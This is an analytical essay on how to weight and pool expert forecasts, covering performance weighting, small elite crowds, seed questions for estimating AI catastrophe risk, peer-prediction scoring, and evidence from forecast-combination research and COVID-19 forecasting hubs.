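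One question shows why pooling distributions helps so much. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. A few very high guesses raised the average of the experts' medians to 533, but the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200.

Evidence is mixed on whether performance weighting brings the median closer to the truth on new questions. In Eggstaff and colleagues' test, the performance-weighted median was closer than the equal-weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions, but these predictions came from heavily overlapping splits of 62 studies. Cooke's 2008 reply mentions earlier work that found no significant difference. The Classical Model doesn't directly reward accurate medians, so any gain in their accuracy is a side benefit.

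### When weighting fails

The advantage of performance weighting depends more on the quality of the best expert than on the size of the panel or the number of seeds. In the 49 studies, performance weighting's combined score was typically 2.1 times equal weighting's when the best expert had a calibration score above 0.5, and only 1.2 times when the best expert scored lower. In a study of surgery for obstetric fistula, all eight experts did badly. When Cooke set the weights using one or two seeds at a time, performance weighting beat equal weighting in only 21 of 55 trials. An expert could do well on one or two questions, receive most of the weight, and then do badly on the rest.

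Even when performance weighting works on average, the weights in any one study can be arbitrary. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every possible group of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one group, and seven of them had weights ranging from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

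In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues found that performance weighting gave a modest gain but did not guarantee one. They used forecasts from 58 people who had worked in eight groups and answered 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a reef would find. The median group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights, 0.50 with global weights and 0.60 with item weights. Its calibration score was 0.36 under all three, so the gain again came from narrower ranges. In some groups, the weighted pool's best estimates were less accurate than the median individual's.

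Hemming and colleagues tested the weights on the same questions they used to set them, so even the modest gain may be overstated. They also found that small technical choices could matter as much as the weights. The true answer to two questions was zero, which the scoring rule treated as falling below everyone's range. Changing those two answers to 0.000011 raised the median calibration score from about 0.36 to above 0.53 for nearly every method, including equal weighting.

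Seed questions also take time to prepare. Although scientists monitor the reef closely, Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions about it that would resolve within three to six months. They leave decision-makers to judge whether the improvement is worth the effort.

### Averaging the best few

An organiser who doesn't trust precise weights can use past performance to choose a handful of people and then weight them equally. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, describe a panel of five people who forecast attendance at film screenings, with average errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. Treating those figures as root-mean-square errors, and assuming the forecasters err independently and lean neither high nor low, gives the following typical errors:

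| Forecasters averaged | Errors if the ranking is right | Errors if the ranking is no better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 10 | 33 |
| Top 2 | 11 | 23 |
| Top 3 | 12 | 19 |
| All 5 | 15 | 15 |

Trusting the top forecaster saves five people per screening if the ranking is right but loses 18 if it is worthless. Averaging the top three saves about half as many if the ranking is right and loses only four if it is worthless. Choosing a few people is therefore a hedge that works best when past scores give some indication of who is good but can't reliably identify the best person.

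The most accurate economic forecaster in one period can rank much lower in the next. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists in the second half of 2005. For the first half of 2006, his forecasts ranked 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation.

Mannes and colleagues tested averaging only the top few people's estimates, using 40 sets of laboratory estimates and about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists from 1969 to 2009. Averaging the top three to six people consistently beat relying on the top person, and did at least as well as averaging everyone. Their later paper, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), used simulations and 90 existing datasets to recommend choosing five people. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that small, elite crowds also beat larger ones in a forecasting competition, whether the forecasters traded in a market or answered polls.

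The approach needs a large pool to choose from. In Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll says it is meant for cases with 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people. A typical Classical Model panel has about ten, so choosing five removes only the weaker half. That may still be worthwhile, since the full Classical Model often gives weight to only one or two experts.

### What the tests hold constant

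In all the cross-validation studies, experts answered the training and test questions in the same elicitation, so the field and the experts' knowledge were the same for both. Splitting the questions differently can't show how the weights would perform after the field changed. The shuffling test has the same limit. The reef forecasts concerned future events, but the forecasters made them all at once and the outcomes were known within months.

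The economists are a partial exception, because Mannes and colleagues ranked them on earlier forecasts and tested them on later ones. They gave recent forecasts more weight than old ones, which helps if the best forecasters change. But they reported accuracy over the whole period, without separating the quarters just after a sudden economic change from the quieter ones.

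## Can seed questions identify who is right about AI risk?

Experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others from the same set. To justify weighting experts on AI risk this way, accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years must also predict accuracy about a catastrophe decades away. The XPT comes closest to testing that. It can show whether the people with the best short-run scores tend to give high or low estimates of risk, but it can't show who is right about 2100.

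### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions with their estimates of several risks by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute also sorted participants into four groups by accuracy, and the groups' median risk estimates showed no consistent trend.

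The participants disagreed widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. If accurate forecasters had leaned towards either side, an organiser could have moved the pooled estimate that way.

If experts' accuracy on seed questions is unrelated to their beliefs about AI risk, mild weights would leave the pooled estimate roughly where it was, but sharp weights could move it a long way for no good reason. The Classical Model often keeps only one or two experts, and their risk estimates would be close to a random draw from the panel.

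The short-run questions may have tested the wrong skill. The forecasters most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage that a reader quotes below the institute's announcement. Forecasters who agree about the next few years will get similar scores, no matter who is right about 2100.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives an example. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expected AGI in around 2031, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI, so they could give identical forecasts of next year's scores and still disagree about what happens after that.

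XPT participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of the risk from engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Their answers about AI may therefore partly reflect a general outlook on danger, which questions about benchmarks don't test.

The other explanation is that 38 questions are too few to measure forecasting skill reliably. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Suppose the real correlation between forecasting skill and beliefs about risk is 0.3, but skill accounts for only a quarter of the variation in scores and luck for the rest. Luck would then shrink the observed correlation to 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which the tournament could easily have missed. Also, only a few of the questions were about AI.

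Asking more questions of the same kind will help if the problem is too few questions, but not if the questions test the wrong skill. The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 should help show which explanation is right, since the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-run risk.

Records from other contests don't establish who is right either. Another reader of the announcement noted that several forecasters with strong records, including the group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that people in the same community may influence each other.

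### How little quiet questions teach

An organiser might try to test risk estimates more directly, by asking about rare disasters that could happen soon. Suppose one expert gives each of a series of independent events a 1% chance, and another gives each a 5% chance. When an event doesn't happen, the evidence favours the first expert by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042 to 1. To favour the first expert by 20 to 1, the number of quiet questions n has to satisfy

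(0.99/0.95)ⁿ ≥ 20

which gives n = ln 20 / ln(0.99/0.95) = 72.6, so it takes 73 questions in a row on which nothing happens.

Even if the first expert is right, the chance of 73 quiet questions in a row is only 48%. A single event favours the second expert by 5 to 1, which cancels out the evidence from about 39 quiet questions. Allowing for such setbacks, it takes about 121 questions on average to reach 20 to 1 in favour of a correct 1% forecaster.

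| Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Quiet questions needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 332 |
| 1% | 2% | 296 |
| 1% | 5% | 73 |
| 1% | 10% | 32 |
| 1% | 20% | 15 |
| 20% | 60% | 5 |

The last row shows why questions with middling probabilities make better seeds. If two experts disagree about five such questions, those five can separate them as well as 73 questions about rare events.

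Waiting for the target question to resolve hardly helps. If the century passes without a catastrophe, that outcome will favour the XPT superforecasters' 9% forecast over the experts' 20% by only 0.91/0.80, or 1.14 to 1. An extinction would favour the experts by 6 to 1, but nobody would be alive to adjust the weights.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests using simulated worlds to give forecasters practice with probabilities below 1%. A simulation can produce thousands of rare events in an afternoon, so it could also show whether events a forecaster gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. It would not test the forecaster's knowledge of AI, though.

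That skill is worth testing because a question's format can change people's estimates of small probabilities. When the XPT's organisers surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An institute employee, speaking personally, expected a weaker effect among experts and superforecasters, but even a much weaker effect could be larger than the fivefold gap between 1% and 5%.

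### Records earned on other questions

In 2022, an organiser could reasonably have given superforecasters most of the weight, since they had long records of accuracy and most AI experts had none. But those records came mainly from politics and economics. On the XPT's four questions about AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Weighting the two groups equally would have given 17%, and putting 80% of the weight on superforecasters would have given 13%.

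Giving more weight to the group with the better record therefore made the pooled forecast slightly worse. For the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, it would have helped slightly. Equal weights would have given $4.00 a kilogram and the 80:20 weights $4.30, while the actual cost was $7.50. In both cases, the error the groups shared was far larger than any difference the weights could make.

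People with good records of forecasting AI may now be less accurate than they were. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that they earned those records when AI's future depended mostly on technical progress, which they could forecast by taking trend lines seriously. Nardo thinks politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture will increasingly decide what happens, and that these are much harder to predict.

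Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents, and it came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. It also predicted a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological blocs, neither of which happened as described. Similarly, Nardo considers the technical forecasts in *AI 2027* roughly on track, but it also predicted that China would centralise its AI labs by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

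This evidence comes mostly from one forecaster, who worked on both scenarios. The survey in which 421 people made forecasts about 2025 supports the same conclusion, since they predicted benchmark scores more accurately than revenue or public concern. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data on real-world effects, which better record-keeping could partly fix.

Nardo also notes that the 2021 scenario described one specific future five years away, while *AI 2027*'s team worked for months and still left more uncertainty about the next two years. This is weaker evidence, because someone can write a specific scenario without being confident in it, and giving wider ranges may just be more honest.

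Nardo's argument also leaves open how the weights should change. Weights depend on forecasters' relative skill, and a question can get harder for everyone without changing their ranking. Someone who saw the technical trends early may still understand AI politics better than others. But if the argument is right, superforecasters' records in politics become more relevant to predicting how governments will respond to AI, even though they underestimated benchmark scores. An organiser can use both the political and technical records by scoring each part of the risk separately.

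### Writing seeds for each link

Engineers have long estimated the risk of rare disasters by splitting them into parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* takes inspiration from the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a nuclear accident down into observable events, estimated the probability of each, and combined them. A typical argument for AI catastrophe has at least four links. A model must be capable enough to do great harm, someone must misuse it or it must act harmfully on its own, the safeguards must fail, and the response must come too late. Each link can supply seed questions, such as these:

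| Link | Example of a seed question |
|---|---|
| Capability | How long a task will the best model complete at 80% success a year from now? |
| Misuse | How many attacks by AI agents will a named security agency confirm next year? |
| Safeguards | Will outside testers get prohibited help from the next leading model within a week of its release? |
| Response | Will the US Congress require AI developers to report serious incidents by the end of next year? |

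An expert's score on a link should affect only the weight of their judgments about that link. Otherwise someone who forecasts benchmark scores well would gain influence over estimates of how police forces or legislatures will behave.

This method can't cover every route to a catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that the engineering approach assumes analysts can identify most failures in advance, which is much less true of AI than of a reactor. Seed questions drawn from known links can't test whether an expert would notice an unknown one.

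The seed questions within each link should overlap as little as possible. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe sets of early-warning questions that experts chose for being closely related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to each other. One breakthrough could decide all ten questions in a set about mathematics benchmarks, so the set could be a weaker test than its length suggests.

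Seed questions should have answers that don't exist yet when the experts respond. If the answer to a question about AI is already on record, an expert may have seen it and forgotten where, and anyone can look it up online. The problem is worse when the forecasters are AI models. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims that models match superforecasters when those claims are based on questions that had already resolved, because many of the studies report that answers may have leaked to the models.

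Forecasters should also all start from the same information. In the survey about 2025, the organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after it opened, so early and late respondents saw different figures. A forecaster's score then partly reflects when they answered. To avoid this, organisers can close a round quickly or compare only people who answered in the same week.

A seed question also needs a reliable answer. For the same survey, Epoch AI first recorded a best score of 66.3% on OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, enough to change who looked most accurate. The RE-Bench result covered only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and two of the strongest models had not been tested on it. Some forecasters also predicted scores above what appears to be the maximum, about 1.82, so a good question should state the range of possible scores.

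Interested parties can also make a seed question unusable. The survey's question about OpenAI's danger rating for persuasion could not be answered after OpenAI dropped the category. When a company controls the measure, the organiser should name a second source in advance.

### When to retire a seed

Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, and they note that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Given that pace, it is sensible to use seed questions that resolve in six to 24 months. Questions that resolve within a few weeks mostly test whether an expert has read the latest news. Those that take longer than two years may resolve after the benchmark has saturated, and possibly too late for the organiser to use them to set weights.

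Sarma and colleagues also propose events that should make planners reconsider long timelines, such as AI completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both could serve as milestones, although the second needs a precise definition of "substantially". Their suggestions for better benchmarks, including secret test questions and new question sets each month, would also help keep seed questions fresh.

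A seed question should be retired once scores approach the ceiling, because everyone's forecast will then be close to the truth. It should also be retired if the answer leaks, or if the experts' forecasts have become too similar to tell the experts apart. Results from retired questions can stay in the record with their dates, because deleting them would make it impossible to check later whether the old scores predicted anything.

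The AI Futures Project and AI Digest's survey about 2026 comes fairly close to covering several links, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, how much AI helps its users, and public opinion. People can skip questions, though, so an organiser who used the survey to set weights would have to correct for some people choosing easier ones.

### Choosing questions with conditional trees

A question can satisfy all these rules and still have little to do with catastrophe. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of finding near-term questions whose answers should change people's minds about the long run. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that probability and had at least a 10% chance of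 happening.

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the probability of the event in each question and how their extinction forecast would change if it did or didn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues used the answers to calculate each question's value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects to learn from the result.

Suppose an expert puts the risk of extinction at 5%. She thinks a warning event has a 20% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 13%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 3% if the event doesn't happen, since 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%. The average change in her estimate, 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 percentage points, is a simple measure of how much she expects to learn. By this measure, an event that would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a 1% chance of happening makes a worse question, because the average change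 is just 0.9 points.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference. Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant.

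The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value of information, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Even a well-chosen question would therefore settle only a small part of the disagreement about extinction.

Informative questions don't always make good seeds. If every expert gives an event the same 30% chance, its outcome may change everyone's view of AI risk, but it can't show whose record is better. Several of the top questions also have the problem of quiet results because they concern rare harms. One is whether AI systems will restrict the rights or assets of a large group of people by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The third-best question, on revenue from deep learning by 2030, may be a more practical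 seed because revenue changes every year.

The value of information also depends on how people expect to revise their estimates, and they may not revise them that way. An expert who says a warning event would double her estimate may find reasons to dismiss the event when it happens. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check this as questions begin to resolve in 2030.

Who chooses the seed questions also matters. Superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harms, whereas experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI with human intentions. The study was too small to establish this difference firmly, and nearly all the experts were highly worried while the superforecasters were sceptical. Still, seed questions chosen by only one group could mostly test what that group thinks is important, so both groups should nominate them.

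### Scoring experts against each other

Some methods avoid the wait for outcomes by scoring experts on how well they predict other people's answers. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser splits accurate forecasters into two teams and rewards each person for predicting the other team's median. The organiser can calculate the score as soon as both teams have answered, even for a question about 2100.

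*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method in a randomised experiment on questions that did resolve. Forecasters scored reciprocally were as accurate as those scored on outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their answers converged, and Karger and colleagues judged the resulting ranking of policies reasonable in hindsight.

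The results show that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to work hard on a question, but not that it works when the whole group is wrong. On the XPT's Mathematical Olympiad question, superforecasters gave the actual outcome a probability of 2.3%. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded this shared error, because a superforecaster who expected colleagues to say about 2% would have scored very well, while one who reported a personal belief of 60% would have scored terribly.

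Karger and colleagues acknowledge related problems. In one of their examples, three forecasters win a prize only if their estimates of deaths from pandemics over the next century match. They would win if they all worked seriously on a model and said 500 million, but also if they all did a quick search and said 100 million, or all said zero. The problem disappears if everyone knows that at least one person will do the work honestly and that honest work leads to the same answer, but experts on AI risk often work hard and reach very different answers.

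A well-known number can also become the safe answer. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that in peer-prediction schemes, answers that reveal nothing can score at least as well as honest ones. If AI researchers know that their colleagues' published median for extinction is 5%, repeating 5% may score very well whatever they believe.

Private information is also a problem, because someone who knows something the other team doesn't will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But this doesn't work for an unreleased model, because the other team can't find out what a company has kept secret. The company's employees therefore have a reason to leave their most useful evidence out of their forecasts.

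Drazen Prelec and colleagues developed the "surprisingly popular" method to identify the correct answer when only a minority of experts give it. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how many others will give the same one. If 30% of experts say that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050, but the panel expected only 15% to say so, the method picks "yes". The idea is that people who know something unusual often expect most others to disagree, while the majority underestimates how many people know it.

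A new mistake can look the same. If 30% of the panel has just accepted a bad argument and the others haven't noticed, the wrong answer will be surprisingly popular. This is a serious weakness for questions about AI, where opinions can change within weeks and experts' impressions of what their colleagues think may be months old.

A third approach scores forecasters on how close they are to a corrected version of the crowd's forecast. A single outcome is a noisy test, since a perfect forecast of 30% will look bad three times in ten. *WOMAC* (2025) proposes training a model on past forecasts and outcomes, using it to estimate the probability of each new event, and scoring people against that estimate. This can reduce the effect of luck when the estimate is unbiased. But if forecasts were roughly right in the training period and have since all become too low, the model's estimates will be close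 to the new consensus, and the people who share the error will get the best scores.

The XPT gives some reason to be cautious about scores of this kind. Participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used this as one of three reasons to prefer superforecasters' lower estimates to those of experts. But when the short-run questions later resolved, the participants who had predicted them more accurately did not tend to give lower risk estimates. Predicting people's views and predicting events may be different skills.

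The pattern may not hold for other subjects. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about the possibility of conscious computers, people's accuracy in predicting their peers was largely unrelated to their own beliefs. Of about 50 correlations, four were significant at the 5% level, and chance would produce two or three. None remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Each person's accuracy was measured with only two questions, so the survey could have missed a real connection.

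Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call such scores a "silver standard" and say organisers should treat them warily until they prove useful on questions with real answers. They propose asking people to predict both the outcome and the other team's forecast. Organisers could then use the second prediction for quick feedback and check it against the first when the question resolves. This is sensible because weights for AI risk would not have to depend on peer scores in the meantime.

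### The dispute over LEAP's wording

Questions about other people's views can also confuse the people answering them. LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of its panelists would, in 2030, choose each one as the best description of what had happened. The first version of its report said the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

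titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the difference. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. LEAP scores answers by squared error, which makes 36% her best answer. Under a score based on absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, because that is the more likely result. Neither number is her actual belief of 23%.

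Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a survey, especially after reading more than three pages of scenarios. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. Some of LEAP's respondents probably gave their own probability while others tried to predict the panel, and nobody can now tell the two groups apart. The 28% for slow progress is also a predicted share of votes and has the same ambiguity.

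The institute corrected the wording of its report and defended the question. Ezra Karger argued that even if a panelist will call progress rapid whatever happens, it is useful to have him predict what his colleagues will say, and researchers can reward him for being right. The institute also wanted a question it could score in 2030, when people may disagree about which scenario came true. titotal accepted that this was a good reason to include some such questions, but replied that one answer can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who expects a 50% vote for "rapid" might think rapid progress has an even chance, or might think the panelists will answer at random.

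titotal's solution is to ask for the probability of each scenario first, then ask how the panel will vote if a given scenario comes true. The first answer shows what experts believe about AI, and LEAP can score the second when the panel votes. That score would show how well an expert understands the panel, which is a poor basis for deciding how much their estimate of catastrophe should count.

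## Does equal weighting do better after a shift?

Equal weighting does better when a shift reverses the forecasters' accuracy ranking, because performance weights then favour the wrong people. It has no such advantage when everyone gets worse but the ranking stays the same. An organiser therefore has to judge how likely a reversal is. The concentration of the weights also matters, since a pool that relies on one or two people loses more accuracy if the ranking reverses.

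### When two forecasters trade places

Suppose two forecasters repeatedly estimate some quantity. Neither leans high or low, and their errors are independent. The first forecaster's errors have a variance of 1 and the second's have a variance of 4, so the second's typical error is twice as large. If the first gets weight w, the pool's mean squared error (the average of its squared misses) is

w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4

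The squared error is lowest at w = 0.8, where it equals 0.8. Equal weights give 1.25, so the best weights cut the squared error by 36%.

Suppose the field changes and the two forecasters swap places in accuracy. An organiser who keeps the old weights now gives 80% of the weight to the worse forecaster, and the squared error rises to 0.64 × 4 + 0.04 × 1 = 2.6. Equal weights still give 1.25. Compared with equal weights, the old weights reduced the error by 0.45 before the swap and increase it by 1.35 after. If p is the chance of a swap, the two methods tie when 0.45 × (1 − p) = 1.35 × p, which gives p = 0.25. Above that, equal weights are better on average.

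A bigger gap in accuracy increases both the gain and the loss from using the old weights, but it doesn't change this threshold. The pool's extra error grows with the square of the distance between the weight used and the best weight. Before the swap, the best weight is 0.8, which is 0.3 from the equal weight of 0.5. After the swap, the best weight is 0.2, which is still 0.3 from the equal weight but 0.6 from the old one. The old weights then produce four times as much extra error as equal weights, so they add three times as much error after the swap as they saved before it. This ratio is the same for any accuracy gap, even when the two forecasters' errors are correlated.

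The gap does matter if the organiser relies entirely on the better forecaster, as the Classical Model sometimes does:

| Error variances | Best weights | Equal weights win above this chance of a swap | The same threshold if the better forecaster gets all the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 25% | Equal weights always win |
| 1 and 4 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 25% | 8% |
| 1 and 9 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 25% | 19% |
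| 1 and 25 | 0.96 and 0.04 | 25% | 23% |

A full swap is an extreme case. If the shift only erased the difference, leaving both forecasters with a variance of 2.5, the combined forecast would have a variance of 1.7 under the old weights and 1.25 under equal weights. The loss from keeping the old weights would equal their advantage before the shift, so equal weights would be better only if the chance of such a shift were above 50%. If both forecasters' variances grew by the same proportion, the old weights would still be best.

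Equal weights are also the safest choice for an organiser who doesn't know which forecaster is better. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 might give a squared error of 0.8 or 2.6, depending on which forecaster gets the larger weight. Equal weights give 1.25 either way, and no other weights can guarantee a lower error. The same reasoning applies to larger panels. If one of ten forecasters is about to miss by 20 and nobody knows which, equal weighting limits the effect on the average to 2, while giving one person half the weight could put it off by 10.

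That argument applies only when the organiser has little idea how likely a swap is. An organiser with good reason to put the chance at 10% can expect a squared error of 0.98 from the old weights. Choosing equal weights to avoid the worst case would raise the expected squared error to 1.25.

### Why the simple average is hard to beat

In the example, the organiser knew how accurate each forecaster was. In practice, organisers have to estimate accuracy from past results, and the estimates can be poor even if nothing in the field has changed. The simple average often matches or beats more sophisticated weighting, a finding economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports this pattern in real data and simulations.

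*A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) argues that equal weights often beat estimated weights because of estimation error. A short record makes some forecasters look better than they are, so weights estimated from it partly reflect luck. Equal weights avoid this error because the organiser doesn't have to estimate them.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, work out the cost. If the errors in the estimated weight are unrelated to the forecasts, and the weight is right on average, the pool's squared error rises by

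variance of the weight × variance of the difference between the two forecasts

In the example, the difference between the forecasts has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. The best weights improve on equal weights by 0.45, so estimation error cancels the improvement once the weight's variance reaches 0.45/5 = 0.09. This corresponds to a typical error of 0.3, which equals the distance between the best weight, 0.8, and the equal weight, 0.5. In general, estimated weights do worse than equal weights when the typical error in the weight is greater than the distance between the best weight and the equal weight.

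Weighting forecasters of similar skill is therefore worthwhile only when they have long records. If two forecasters' errors have variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weight for the more accurate one is 0.6. Equal weighting gives 0.5, so an estimated weight has to be within about 0.1 of the best one to improve on it. That takes roughly 23 past questions if the errors follow a bell curve. With variances of 1 and 1.2, it takes about 120. The usual ten seed questions would be too few in both cases.

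Claeskens and colleagues also ran simulations in which they estimated the best weights for two forecasts from 30 past observations. When the forecasts were about equally accurate, the estimated weights gave a squared error 3% to 4% higher than equal weights did. When one forecast was much better, the estimated weights reduced the error by up to about 15%.

They also tried simpler weights based on each forecast's accuracy, ignoring correlations between the forecasts' errors. These did at most about 1% worse when the forecasts were equally accurate, and they kept nearly all of the gain when one was much better. This supports Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore the correlations, since estimating them adds more noise than it removes.

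The simple average's advantage in stable conditions is often tiny. Smith and Wallis re-examined one well-known economic example and concluded that the difference didn't matter in practice. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) cites a proof that equal weights are optimal when every pair of forecasters' errors has the same correlation, but the forecasters must also be equally accurate, as the example with variances of 1 and 4 shows.

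*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disputes the usual explanation. It argues that, with enough data, noise in the weights has little effect on comparisons between pools. Noise in the statistical models that produce the forecasts has a much larger effect and can hide even big differences between sets of weights. If so, some studies that found no benefit from weighting may have been unable to detect one. Under either explanation, a short record is weak evidence for any particular set of weights.

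### Simulated breaks in accuracy

Real records seldom show exactly when a forecaster's accuracy changed. Zhao (2015), in *The Robustness of Forecast Combination in Unstable Environments*, got around this by simulating the forecasters. In one set of simulations, 5 or 30 unbiased forecasters made predictions over 300 periods. At one or three points, every forecaster's error variance changed to a new random value. The table gives each method's squared error as a multiple of the simple average's, for the simulations in which forecasters differed most:

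| Method | 5 forecasters, one break | 5 forecasters, three breaks | 30 forecasters, one break | 30 forecasters, three breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights inversely proportional to squared error over the last 24 periods | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Equal average of those who usually beat the simple average | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.28 | 1.34 |
| Weights that build on all earlier weights | 1.78 | 2.09 | 1.88 | 2.56 |
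| Only the previous period's best forecaster | 2.35 | 2.36 | 3.54 | 3.55 |

The mild weights in the first row beat the simple average even with three breaks. Across all simulations of this kind, their advantage ranged from 0.5% to 9%. The methods in the last two rows did far worse because they reacted too strongly to individual results or relied on old ones for too long. A break alone therefore doesn't make equal weighting the better choice, but it can make aggressive weighting perform very badly.

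These breaks were less severe than a swap because each forecaster's new accuracy was random, which made the old ranking uninformative rather than reversed. There was also plenty of new data to adjust the mild weights, since a result arrived every period and the record contained only post-break results after 24 periods. A panel on AI risk with ten resolved questions a year would need more than two years to collect 24 results, and the field might have changed again by then. Zhao suggests using the simple average when breaks are frequent or past data is very scarce.

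The mild weights helped less with 30 forecasters than with five because the simple average had already removed most of the error that weights could reduce. The individual error variances averaged 3.3, which added 3.3/5 = 0.66 to the squared error of a five-person average but only 3.3/30 = 0.11 with 30 people. A shared, unpredictable shock added another 1 to both.

### COVID-19 forecasts

The COVID-19 pandemic was a test of trained weights under real and repeated shifts. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many research teams and combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) evaluates two ways of combining them. The untrained pool was the equally weighted median of all the forecasts. The trained pools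 used the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave the better ones more weight.

Ray and colleagues developed the methods on US forecasts made up to April 2021. They then fixed the rules and tested them on forecasts made from May 2021 to March 2022, in both the United States and Europe:

| Forecasts | Up to April 2021 | May 2021 to March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths | Trained pools better | Trained pools better |
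| US cases | Trained pools better | Trained pools worse, by about 2,005 and 2,387 |
| European deaths | Not tested | Trained pools worse |
| European cases | Not tested | Trained pools worse |

The figures for US cases are differences in the weighted interval score, which measures how far a forecast's percentiles were from the outcome. The score for a single-number forecast is the size of its error, so a difference of 2,387 is comparable to missing a state's weekly count by another 2,387 cases.

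During the Delta wave, the trained pools increased one model's weight just as its accuracy fell. In June 2021, the team that had been most useful for forecasting cases stopped contributing, and the pools shifted towards a model called Karlen-pypm. In July it was the only model to predict rapid growth at the start of the wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It then kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. Much the same happened with a different model during the Omicron wave in January 2022.

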